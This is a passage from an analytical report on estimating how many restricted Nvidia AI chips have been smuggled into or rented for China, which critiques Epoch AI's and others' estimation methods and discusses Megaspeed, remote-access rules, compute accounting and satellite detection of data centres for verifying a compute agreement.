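C4ADS looked for diverted chips in Chinese procurement contracts instead of relying on prosecutions. It reported in July 2026 that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted American chips for about $1.7 million in contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. The buyers often ordered the chips as a small part of a much larger contract, through regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. In one contract, a state institute under China's industry ministry bought four of Nvidia's older A100 chips from a supplier that Nvidia had not authorised.

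These records show that restricted chips are on sale in China, but they are weaker evidence of recent smuggling. A 2025 contract does not show when the chip entered the country, and A100s were legal to import until October 2022. Some of the examples also do not clearly show a sale of restricted chips. The Shanghai Maritime University record is a tender that had not yet led to a contract, and the record from Peking University's medical campus lists networking and storage equipment and a Huawei server.

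A second study, which C4ADS (2026) published in September, used Southeast Asian trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or about $268,000 each. That is roughly the price of one server, which suggests perhaps 400 chips in all. The study also traces the ownership of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company whose missing chips journalists have reported on.

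C4ADS says that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, and the court cases support this. Prosecutors allege that the Supermicro defendants moved 38 times as much hardware, by value, in about three weeks as C4ADS found in three years of trade data. This is probably because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly, and large smuggling operations have a strong incentive to leave the word "Nvidia" off their customs forms.

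The procurement records are also limited as a model for verification. The universities had no need to hide their purchases from Beijing, so the contracts ended up in Chinese government files that outsiders could read. A covert project run by the Chinese state would presumably keep its contracts out of those files.

### Nvidia's position

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. The Justice Department later said that $510 million worth of servers with Nvidia chips had gone to China in the few weeks before he spoke. Huang may well have believed what he said, since the servers went through Supermicro, and the alleged conspirators were deceiving its compliance staff too.

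By spring 2026 Nvidia was arguing that its checks worked. Within two weeks of the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors charged three more people with plotting to send servers to China through a Thai company. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports Nvidia's response that these would-be smugglers had failed its due diligence and received no chips from it. That defence is fair in the Thai case, but it does not cover the Taiwanese one, where prosecutors say an Nvidia manager falsified the due diligence himself.

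Since then Nvidia has acted as though its earlier approvals were unreliable. The Next Web reports that Nvidia has removed more than half of its Asian customers from the approved list. On 30 November 2026 the company announced a new compliance officer who will report to Huang and the board, just before Huang was due to answer questions in Congress about export controls.

### Why the cases do not give a total

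The prosecutions show that diversion happens in quantities that would matter to an agreement. The $510 million, the Earthmade and Hao Global sums, and the 74 servers from Taiwan add up to about $1 billion of hardware, or 29,000 to 35,000 H100e. Even this minimum is uncertain, because most of it is alleged and the Hao Global figure includes failed attempts.

Prosecutions alone don't establish how much smuggling occurs, because they cover only the schemes that were caught. $1 billion in cases would mean $2 billion in smuggling if the authorities catch half of all diversion, but $20 billion if they catch a twentieth, and the indictments would look the same either way. An increase in cases is also ambiguous, since it could come from more smuggling or from more investigators.

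The known cases plausibly capture more of the total than one might fear. Big schemes account for most of the chips, and they should be easier to find than small ones because they need more people, money and warehouse space. The Supermicro case, the largest known scheme, fits this argument because it did come to light. But it involved billions of dollars of orders and ran for about two years before that, so size alone seems unlikely to guarantee quick exposure.

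The schemes that end in court are also unlikely to be typical. American prosecutors can build a case most easily when a defendant lives in the United States or works for a company that will hand over its records, and each of the four cases involves at least one of these. Suppliers who avoid American territory and banks, or who work for a foreign intelligence service, are much less likely to appear in an indictment, and a covert state project would prefer such suppliers. Prosecutors also leave out shipments they suspect but cannot prove, and the most recent smuggling has had the least time to surface.

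Court cases establish only a minimum for smuggled compute, so estimating the total requires other evidence. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents is about twenty times the documented amount. If all $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers went to China, adding them to the documented amount would reduce that ratio to between six and eight.

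## Statistical estimates of how many chips were smuggled

Analysts estimate the total number of smuggled chips by dividing the number in known cases by the detection rate, which is the share of past smuggling that has been discovered. This rate is very hard to estimate because it depends on how much smuggling nobody has noticed.

The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale*. Its median is 660,000 H100e smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute and about a third of China's. At the upper end of the interval, smuggling would have supplied most of China's AI compute.

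Epoch AI gets these numbers from a Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst gives each uncertain input a range of values and says how likely each value is. A computer then draws one value per input at random, calculates the total, and repeats this many times (200,000 times in a similar simulation by ChinaTalk). The middle result is the median, and discarding the top and bottom 5% leaves the 90% interval. The simulation shows how several uncertainties combine, but it adds no evidence, so more draws can't correct badly chosen ranges.

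### From known cases to a total

Every smuggled chip must leave the lawful supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimates the flow at both points. Its diversion estimate starts from twelve cases in 2024 and 2025, found in indictments and investigative journalism, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. That is eight to ten times what prosecutors have explicitly alleged, mostly because Epoch AI counts all $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers and adds 50,000 chips that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, could not account for. The list is otherwise strict, leaving out attempts known to have failed and counting only 1,776 chips for Hao Global.

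Supermicro (141,000 H100e) and Megaspeed (111,000) make up nine-tenths of the list. Even the Supermicro figure is uncertain, because the indictment gives a dollar amount that Epoch AI had to convert into chips. Epoch AI estimated 80,000 chips for $2.5 billion, or about $31,000 each, even though it assumed that half were the more expensive B200s. At the server prices used above for the court cases, the same money would buy about 51,000 chips, or 90,000 H100e. However, Megaspeed's reported imports averaged about $34,000 per chip, which gives Epoch AI's price some support.

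Epoch AI adjusts the list in three ways. It first discounts individual cases according to the strength of the evidence. For Supermicro, it assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China. For Megaspeed, where there is no indictment, it allows for anything from zero to all 50,000 chips. It then applies a general discount for false or exaggerated allegations, with a median accuracy of 80% and a 90% interval of 61% to 94%. Finally, it divides by the detection rate, which has a median of about 25%. The resulting median estimate is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

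Anyone who skips the first adjustment gets a much higher number:

**282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000 H100e**

The discounts on the two big cases explain most of the gap. Counting Supermicro at three-quarters and Megaspeed at half, the midpoints of their ranges, cuts the list to about 191,000 H100e, and the same division gives about 610,000. Leaving Megaspeed out lowers the result to 430,000. The published median lies between these two results, so the simulation probably counts Megaspeed at less than half or also discounts some of the smaller cases.

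The table repeats the calculation for other detection rates. All figures are in H100e and include the 80% accuracy discount.

| Detection rate | All cases at face value | Supermicro at 75%, Megaspeed at 50% | Supermicro at 75%, Megaspeed at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 million | 1.5 million | 1.1 million |
| 25% | 900,000 | 610,000 | 430,000 |
| 60% | 380,000 | 255,000 | 180,000 |
| 80% | 280,000 | 190,000 | 140,000 |

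The detection rate matters most, since assuming 80% instead of 10% cuts the total eightfold. Dividing by this rate also magnifies any mistake in the list. At a rate of 25%, every H100e on the list adds 3.2 to the total, so the estimate changes by about 180,000 H100e depending on what happened to one company's chips.

The table has a row for 60% because Epoch AI gives two different upper ends for the detection rate. Its main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, while a note gives 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The simulation probably used the interval in the note. Epoch AI draws several of its other inputs from lognormal distributions, in which values above twice the median are as likely as values below half of it. The median of such a distribution is the geometric mean of the two ends of its interval, which is 24.5% for 10% and 60%, matching the note, and 28% for 10% and 80%. The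 discrepancy hardly affects the central estimate of how many chips were smuggled, but it does matter for the low end.

Epoch AI is also more confident about the minimum than its own diversion results justify. It considers a smuggled total above 300,000 H100e almost certain, but a lognormal curve fitted to the published diversion interval implies about a one-in-five chance of a lower total.

### Where the 25% comes from

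Epoch AI says that the detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%) influenced its choice of rate, but it does not name the studies behind these numbers. It considers these crimes better guides than drug smuggling because chip smuggling also involves financial fraud. It also argues that detecting a scheme is easier than intercepting a shipment because an investigator who catches a repeat offender can reconstruct years of earlier deals from the records.

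That last argument is a good one, and the Supermicro case fits it. The analogies are weaker. A tax authority can audit a random sample of returns to see how much evasion its ordinary checks miss. Nobody has done anything similar for chip exports, and American officials cannot do it inside China. Export enforcement also has far fewer resources. A working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), reports that the US export control agency had only six officers posted across East, South and Southeast Asia. It estimates that smugglers moving 100,000 chips a year would make a gross profit of about $900 million, 16 times what the agency spent on enforcement in 2024. These differences alone suggest that the detection rate is lower for chip smuggling than for tax evasion.

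On the other hand, a detection rate based on the number of offenders can be far too low, because the calculation requires the share of computing power that has been found. If there are ten smuggling schemes, one of 100,000 chips and nine of 5,000 each, and investigators find only the largest, they have found 10% of the schemes but 69% of the chips.

Applying one detection rate to every case ignores this difference. Dividing the number of Supermicro chips by 0.25 assumes that for each chip in that scheme, three more went through undiscovered schemes. If investigators find 60% of the volume in large schemes but only 10% in small ones (both invented numbers), the estimate from the discounted list is about 455,000 H100e instead of 610,000. More than half of the 455,000 would come from small schemes, though they make up only about a sixth of the discounted list.

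The detection rate should also rise with time. The Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to Supermicro's Southeast Asian customer long before the indictment made the case public, and other investigations may be at that stage now. A single rate for 2024 and 2025 therefore probably understates the more recent smuggling. A detection rate of 25% is also a poor guide to the detection probability under an agreement, because that probability is the chance of finding a given violation within a stated time, whereas the rate here includes even a scheme that comes to light after three years.

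### Counting sellers inside China

Epoch AI's second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the average number of chips each sells to get the size of the market, so it does not need a detection rate of this kind. Because selling restricted chips is legal within China, sellers advertise, and outsiders can try to count them.

The method comes from Grunewald and Fist. A Wall Street Journal investigation in July 2024 had found more than 70 distributors and contacted 25 of them, and Grunewald and Fist found a similar number in their own search of Chinese websites. After allowing for fake listings, sellers with several shopfronts and sellers who don't advertise, they set a 90% interval of 38 to 150 sellers. For the volume per seller, they used a range of 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The midpoints of these ranges on a lognormal scale are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips a year per seller,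 which gives a total of roughly 118,000 chips a year.

The number of chips per seller is the doubtful part of the estimate. Grunewald and Fist calculate from news reports that the average seller moved about 200 chips a year, which they use as the bottom of their range. At that rate, 75 sellers would have moved only 15,000 chips. Their estimate is higher because reporters had also found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because the most professional smugglers may have avoided the press. Both reasons are sensible, but they raise the estimate nearly eightfold on the basis of a few large orders.

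Epoch AI keeps these ranges for 2024. For 2025 it widens the number of sellers to between 20 and 200 because there was less reporting. It also raises the ceiling on sales for April to July 2025, when Nvidia could not legally sell its H20 chip to China. The Financial Times reported that one dealer, Gate of the Era, sold nearly $400 million worth of chips in that period. The new ceiling, equivalent to 40,000 chips a year, is high enough to include dealers of that size.

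The width of the estimated range also depends on how the simulation draws the sellers' volumes. If it draws each seller's volume independently, large and small volumes cancel out and the range for the whole market is unrealistically narrow. Using one draw for all sellers makes the range unrealistically wide, from 15,000 to 900,000 chips for 75 sellers. Epoch AI compromises by combining a component shared by all sellers with individual variation.

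The last step adds chips that never pass through a dealer because the user arranges the import itself. Epoch AI assumes that 82% of smuggled chips go through dealers (90% interval 57% to 96%) and scales up its estimate accordingly. Little evidence supports this number, and an error in it would matter most for a covert state project, which has strong reason to avoid dealers who advertise. The resale-based estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

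### The effect of averaging

Epoch AI combines the diversion and resale estimates by taking a draw from each and averaging the two, with more weight on diversion. The combined median is 660,000, which is closer to the resale median of 700,000 than to the diversion median of 530,000, even though diversion has more weight. The combined interval is narrower than either original interval, and its lower end of 290,000 is above both of theirs.

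Epoch AI acknowledges this effect, which comes from the shape of the distributions. Suppose two methods each give 200,000, 600,000 or 1.8 million with equal probability, so each has a median of 600,000. Independent draws from the two methods form nine equally likely pairs, and the median of the pairs' averages is one million. This happens because a high draw raises the average by more than a low draw lowers it. Extreme results also become rarer, because an average of 1.8 million requires both draws to be 1.8 million.

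Averaging in this way makes sense if the two methods' errors are independent, because they then tend to offset each other. It makes less sense if the analyst is unsure which method is right, in which case each run of the simulation should pick one method and use its answer. With lognormal curves fitted to the two published results and 60% of the weight on diversion, averaging draws gives about 670,000 (290,000 to 1.5 million), close to Epoch AI's own result. Picking one method per run gives about 600,000, with a 90% interval of roughly 190,000 to 1.9 million.

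The wider interval seems the better summary because the errors on the two sides are unlikely to be independent. Five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence. Epoch AI points out that the Financial Times's estimate that over $1 billion worth of chips reached China during the H20 ban may include some of the same Supermicro servers as the indictment.

### Three estimates from much the same evidence

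Two other estimates are close to Epoch AI's. Grunewald and Fist estimated in June 2025 that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Besides the dealers, they modelled a second pathway in which smugglers set up real cloud companies in Southeast Asia, buy chips openly, and send some of them to China. They assumed between one and ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. They gave only a 20% chance that smugglers were using this pathway on a large scale in 2024, which now looks low given the later suspicions about Megaspeed. However, their approach may also overestimate smuggling, since they say they focused on how large-scale smuggling could succeed and probably underestimated its difficulties.

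ChinaTalk used the estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, counted each chip as one H100e, and added its own simulation for 2025, which gave 312,000. The table shows medians in thousands, with 90% intervals in brackets. It uses the chip counts reported by Epoch AI, which differ slightly from the rounded originals.

| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100e through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 136 (17–772) | – | – |
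| ChinaTalk | uses Grunewald and Fist | 216 (123–388) | 452 (194–1,300) |
| Epoch AI | 169 (66–440) | 280 (110–751) | 663 (294–1,593) |

The estimates differ more in H100e than in number of chips, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, a higher share than in ChinaTalk's simulation.

The three estimates share sources, so their agreement should not count as three separate confirmations. ChinaTalk's total and the resale side of Epoch AI's estimate both build on Grunewald and Fist's numbers. All three rely on the same few newspaper investigations, and the two later estimates also depend heavily on the Supermicro indictment. If the journalists reporting in 2024 believed dealers who exaggerated how much they sold, all three estimates are too high.

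Such models are unstable. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e to 312,000 after the Supermicro indictment. Some increase was reasonable, because the scheme was larger than any known before. But some of the chips in a new case were already in the estimate as undetected. An analyst who adds each new case to the list and keeps dividing by a 25% detection rate will count those chips again, and the total will climb with every indictment even if smuggling hasn't changed. To avoid this, the analyst has to raise the detection rate as the list grows.

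ChinaTalk published a separate estimate by Nick Corvino that uses different evidence, the amount of compute China would need to train and run its AI models. He also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e in total, and the two analysts compared results only after they had finished. This agreement supports the total but is a weak check on the smuggling estimate, because the 90% interval on ChinaTalk's total is 3 million H100e wide. Smuggling could be half or double the estimate without the two totals clearly disagreeing.

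Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs records of the server trade. If the whole gap consists of smuggled AI servers, it comes to between 90,000 and 130,000 H100e at American prices, depending on the chip generation, or roughly half that at Chinese black-market prices. A flow of this size through one country is consistent with a total of several hundred thousand H100e, and the data come from officials who weren't looking for smuggled chips. The gap does not rule out a much larger total, because smugglers also use other routes and false labels.

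According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the ownership database has included estimates of smuggled Nvidia chips since 30 April 2026. Its figures can therefore no longer serve as an independent check on smuggling estimates.

### Estimating the unseen part from two lists

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, can estimate a detection rate from data instead of borrowing it from another crime. Ecologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see how many fish in a second catch have marks. The same method works with two lists of smuggling schemes. Suppose prosecutors know of 20 schemes, journalists know of 15, and five are on both lists. Prosecutors have then found a third of the schemes on the journalists' list. If that list is a fair sample, prosecutors have found about a third of all schemes, so there are about 60. The general formula is the product of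 the two lists' sizes divided by the overlap (20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60). The two lists together contain 30 different schemes, so about 30 more remain unseen.

The estimate depends on the lists being independent. If journalists find schemes by reading indictments, the lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. With ten schemes in common, for example, the formula gives a total of 30, and only five would seem to be missing from both lists. Lists that cover different territory cause the opposite error. Prosecutors mostly catch suppliers with American connections, so a researcher who looks only at purchases by Chinese universities may find none of the same schemes. The estimated total would then be far too high.

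Epoch AI's own tables show how misleading the estimate can be when the sources are linked. The diversion side has twelve cases, the resale side has about six with a stated quantity, and five appear on both. The formula gives a total of 14 schemes, of which 13 would already be known. This result is absurd because the overlapping cases come from news reports that followed the same chips from supplier to buyer.

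C4ADS (2026) comes closer to an independent second list, because its 50 shipments come from trade data. Matching them to known schemes would require company names or serial numbers, and C4ADS's work on Megaspeed would have to be excluded because newspapers had already reported on that company. Even a clean match would help count schemes rather than chips. A regime that recorded serial numbers at the factory could estimate directly how many chips are still missing by comparing those found in two separate searches, such as customs seizures and data centre inspections.

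### Allegations since the estimates

Since April 2026, new prosecutions in California and Taiwan have added only about 10,000 H100e to the known cases. Two other reports from this period affect the estimate much more, in opposite directions. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, notes that Nvidia now says it has identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. If that is correct, the right-hand column of the detection-rate table applies, and the diversion estimate falls to around 430,000 H100e at a 25% detection rate.

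The other report would raise the estimate. According to The Information, which cites two people who know her, a Megaspeed executive helped arrange at least $7.5 billion worth of shipments through other Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. The average price of about $31,000 per chip suggests mostly H100-generation hardware, and so very roughly 240,000 H100e. That is more than the 157,000 chips on Epoch AI's list. Grunewald says it is unclear how much overlaps with Megaspeed's own purchases, and some of the chips may also appear in other known cases.

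If the claim is true and there is no overlap, journalists and prosecutors together know of about 400,000 smuggled chips, while Epoch AI's median estimate of the total is 466,000. Either most smuggling has been discovered, which would be surprising for such a profitable trade, or the total is well above the median. The second seems more likely, but a single report from two unnamed sources is not enough to be sure.

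None of the three estimates covers 2026. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the US government allowed their sale there in December 2025, so legal sales have probably not replaced smuggling. But Epoch AI suggests that the recent disruption of several large smuggling operations may have reduced smuggling.

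## Compute diverted or rented through cloud providers

Cloud companies can be involved in three of the four routes to hidden compute: diversion, rented cloud time and forbidden work on declared clusters. News reports often confuse these three routes, which call for different checks. Inspectors could detect diversion by counting the chips in a company's data centres. With rented time or forbidden work, no chips are missing, so inspectors need to know who used the chips and what for.

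### Megaspeed

The largest suspected diversion by a cloud company involves Megaspeed, which began as a spin-off of the Chinese gaming company 7Road. Megaspeed rents Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to customers including Alibaba. According to Thairath Online's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, customs records show that Megaspeed brought at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs into Malaysia and Indonesia between 2023 and November 2025. They were worth at least $4.6 billion, and more than half were Blackwells. Bloomberg also reported, in a passage quoted by Epoch AI, that Nvidia had catalogued hardware equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves roughly 50,000 chips missing, the figure given in Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases.

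Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it cooperated with American inspections and has hired a US law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Nvidia now says it has identified substantially all of the chips, but it is hardly a neutral source because it sold them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, also lost his job for almost two weeks in November 2026 over personal relationships, including one with Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

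The US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for sales records. The following month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

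On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. The companies now need licences for American technology, which officials will normally refuse to grant. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion in the rule but did not say that any took place. No criminal charges against Megaspeed had become public by then. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Singapore investigated Alice Huang and released her because it had no basis to prosecute, but is still looking into whether the company broke Singaporean law.

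The blacklisting came 17 months after the inspection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for failing to act, while President Trump said the Commerce Secretary had been careful not to upset China. A government that suspects a violation may therefore wait a long time to respond, for reasons that have little to do with the evidence.

### Why the gap does not prove diversion

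Some of the 50,000 chips may have been in storage. The import total runs to November 2025, but Nvidia's staff could count only the chips they found when they visited. Bridge Data Centres, a Malaysian company, had reserved 68.4 MW for Megaspeed, enough for about 38,000 Blackwells at the density of Meta's 150 MW site. A company waiting for that much space could easily have tens of thousands of chips in warehouses. But Bridge told its lenders in February 2026 that another firm had taken all of that capacity, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). Any chips meant for those buildings had to go elsewhere.

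The two counts may also cover different things. If a server entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia, both countries could have recorded it as an import. Megaspeed could have sold or moved hardware to a third country without any of it reaching China.

Another summary of the Bloomberg investigation, on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, suggests that the counts really are mismatched. It reports that Nvidia's visitors saw only a few thousand Blackwells. If the full inventory also contained only a few thousand, about 80,000 of its 86,000 chips would be older models. But Megaspeed imported fewer than 68,000 older chips, because more than half of its 136,000 chips were Blackwells. The visitors probably saw the chips before the full inventory was taken, or else the customs records are incomplete. In either case, subtracting 86,000 from 136,000 gives only a rough estimate of how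 many chips are missing.

Even if Megaspeed's census finds 136,000 chips, the count alone won't be conclusive, because replicas allegedly fooled the inspectors in the Supermicro case. An audit led by the company's own lawyers would be much more convincing if outsiders could repeat parts of it.

### Renting chips outside China

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate covers only chips that physically entered China. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because American rules generally allowed such rentals when Epoch AI published the estimate in April 2026, as long as the provider complied with sanctions lists and some restrictions on end use.

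The best-documented case is a deal between ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian provider. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the two companies planned to install 36,000 B200s in Malaysia for about $2.5 billion. Aolani said the hardware it was operating at the time was worth about $100 million. With so much of its capacity going to one customer, Aolani would be close to running a private data centre for ByteDance.

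The 36,000 chips equal about 90,000 H100e, roughly a seventh of Epoch AI's median estimate for the compute smuggled into China through 2025. At 40% utilisation, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in under eight hours, 10²⁵ in just over three days and 10²⁷ in ten to eleven months.

Alibaba has also trained its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to press reports cited by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Customs officers looking for chips would have found none, because the chips never crossed the Chinese border.

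Under an agreement, rented compute would count as hidden only if the regime did not know about the forbidden work. If Aolani declared its chips and ByteDance truthfully reported its jobs, they would add nothing to hidden compute. If ByteDance used a false name to train a forbidden model on all the chips, that would add 90,000 H100e for as long as the work lasted, even though every chip was registered. Analysts should attribute that compute to the user, since an estimate of what a Chinese project could do would otherwise omit compute outside China. They should then leave it out of Malaysia's total.

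### American rules on remote access

The United States began to restrict these rentals on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" compute to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also introduced the licences for chips going to Malaysia and the four other transit countries.

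If officials assess each data centre separately, a Chinese company could rent a modest amount from each of many providers without any single rental counting as "significant".

Congress may go further. In a report written before the rule, the House committee recommended licences for cloud access and urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department restrict cloud access as it does exports. *US blacklists Megaspeed* reports that other export-control bills are on course to be included in the year-end defence legislation, but does not list the Remote Access Security Act among them.

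Nvidia has defended overseas rentals as a way to preserve American leadership in AI. There is also a decent case that they help verification. A chip in a Malaysian data centre stays within reach of inspectors, and its owner can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. A chip inside China offers neither advantage unless the Chinese government cooperates. A strict ban on rentals might also push some customers towards smuggled chips, which are harder to monitor. But the case for rentals depends on the owner knowing who the customer is.

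### Identifying customers

Customer identification works much as it does in banking. Before renting out chips, the provider checks the customer's legal identity, who owns and controls it, who is paying and what the work is for. The provider then records how much compute the customer uses and reports anyone who uses more than a set amount.

American companies could supply many of these records. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. They found that American companies operate 48% of the projects by investment value, and 56% of those with reported AI uses. The US government can claim legal authority over these companies wherever their buildings are. But the researchers could not identify an operator for a quarter of the value of the AI projects. They also had little information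 about China, and their data stop in 2024.

Even an honest provider can have difficulty identifying the real customer, because it may learn little about a company's owners from the name on the contract. Apex Enterprise Solutions, which was blacklisted with Megaspeed, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to a CNBC report cited by Bot Mutiny, but the blacklisting rule does not name a parent company. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips. C4ADS found that Megaspeed has a complex ownership structure and that its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

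A customer can also stay below a reporting threshold by splitting its work. Suppose providers must report any customer that uses 10²⁴ operations, and a covert project needs 10²⁵. If the project spreads the work evenly over 11 accounts under different names, each will stay below the threshold and look to its provider like an ordinary customer with a fairly small job. The project could train on 2,900 H100s at one provider for nine days, save the weights and continue at the next, so it would not have to link distant sites together.

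Splitting the work across more accounts raises the risk of exposure, because each account needs another false identity that could fail. If every account has an independent 5% chance of exposure, a project with 11 accounts has a 43% chance of losing at least one. If the threshold were cut to 10²³ operations, the project would need 101 accounts, and the chance would rise above 99%. But the lower threshold would also cover anyone who used about 29 H100s for 100 days, which probably includes many universities and start-ups. The chances of exposure may also be far from independent, since one convincing reseller could rent all the compute in its own name and then divide it among its customers.

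The obvious remedy is to add up usage across accounts and providers that share an owner or a source of payment. This would require competing companies in several countries to pool confidential customer records, and any provider that did not take part would leave a gap. The records would also be of little use if a provider was helping the customer to cheat.

### Compute accounting inside declared clusters

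When the operator itself may be cheating, inspectors need evidence from the machines. Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, which checks whether a cluster's declared work adds up to the amount of computing it did.

The operator first declares its jobs, including the code, the data and the resulting models. Inspectors rerun parts of these jobs on a separate cluster that both sides trust, to see whether they produce the declared results. Power meters or other sensors in the data centre provide an independent estimate of how much computing took place. Subtracting the verified jobs from that estimate leaves the unexplained computing:

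**unexplained compute = compute estimated from sensors − compute needed for the verified jobs**

A small percentage of a large cluster's time can be a lot of compute. If 5% of the time on a cluster of one million H100e is unexplained, the unexplained compute equals 50,000 H100e running full time. The operator could set aside 50,000 H100e for secret work, or use the whole cluster for it for 72 minutes a day. The table shows how long different unexplained shares of such a cluster would take to reach the proposed limits, at 40% utilisation.

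| Unexplained share | Equivalent running full time | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 H100e | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 1% | 10,000 H100e | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 5% | 50,000 H100e | 14 hours | 6 days | 19 months |
| 10% | 100,000 H100e | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

Accounting accurate to within 5% could therefore rule out a secret run of 10²⁷ operations on this cluster within a year, but it would be useless for enforcing a limit of 10²⁴. To rule out a run of that size over 100 days, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.03% of the cluster's time, which seems well beyond what power meters could support.

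Unexplained chip time may have an innocent cause, since chips sit idle between jobs and engineers restart runs after breakdowns. Power readings can help separate idle chips from busy ones, but a forbidden training run can draw much the same power as a permitted one.

Diverted compute is harder to detect when the operator's records appear to account for all the chips' time. Suppose a training job uses the chips at 40% of their peak speed, but the operator claims that it managed only 38%. The job then appears to take all the available time but finishes in 95% of it, leaving 5% for other work. On the million-H100e cluster, this false claim of two percentage points would hide the equivalent of 50,000 H100e. Inspectors can catch this only if they know how fast the job should have run on that hardware. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem, along with detecting code and data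 designed to fool the partial reruns.

Duplicated operations cause a similar difficulty. Developers often calculate the same intermediate results twice because storing them would take too much memory. A job can therefore legitimately involve more computation than the finished model seems to require, which lets a dishonest operator claim duplication that never happened. Baker and colleagues outline ways to handle this.

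Compute accounting doesn't cover chips outside the declared cluster. Even inside it, a perfect match between the totals doesn't show that the declared jobs were allowed, so inspectors have to test the models as well. Baker and colleagues propose combining accounting with other methods, such as devices that intercept the data passing between chips, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers. They expect operators could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, whereas interviews and whistleblower programmes could start with relatively little preparation.

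## Tests of finding hidden data centres by physical signs

Inspectors can audit a cluster only if they know where it is. If chip records, customer files and smuggling investigations have not led them to it, they have to look for the building itself. A large data centre is fairly conspicuous because it turns nearly all its electricity into heat, which it has to release outdoors. Open tests suggest that analysts can recognise such sites from above, but the owners in those tests were not trying to hide anything.

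### What gives a data centre away

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. The most useful is cooling equipment, which appears in satellite images as rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows along the walls. A nearby substation connects the site to the grid, although in China it is often inside its own building.

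Electricity use is another sign. Utility records will show that a data centre's consumption hardly changes at night, when most commercial buildings use much less power. The power lines are also visible from space. Scher and colleagues point out that even public satellite images show the lines that feed aluminium smelters, which need a similar amount of power.

Infrared satellites can look for the heat directly. Scher and Thiergart suggest searching for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. At that resolution, a 2,000-square-metre building covers about 160 pixels.

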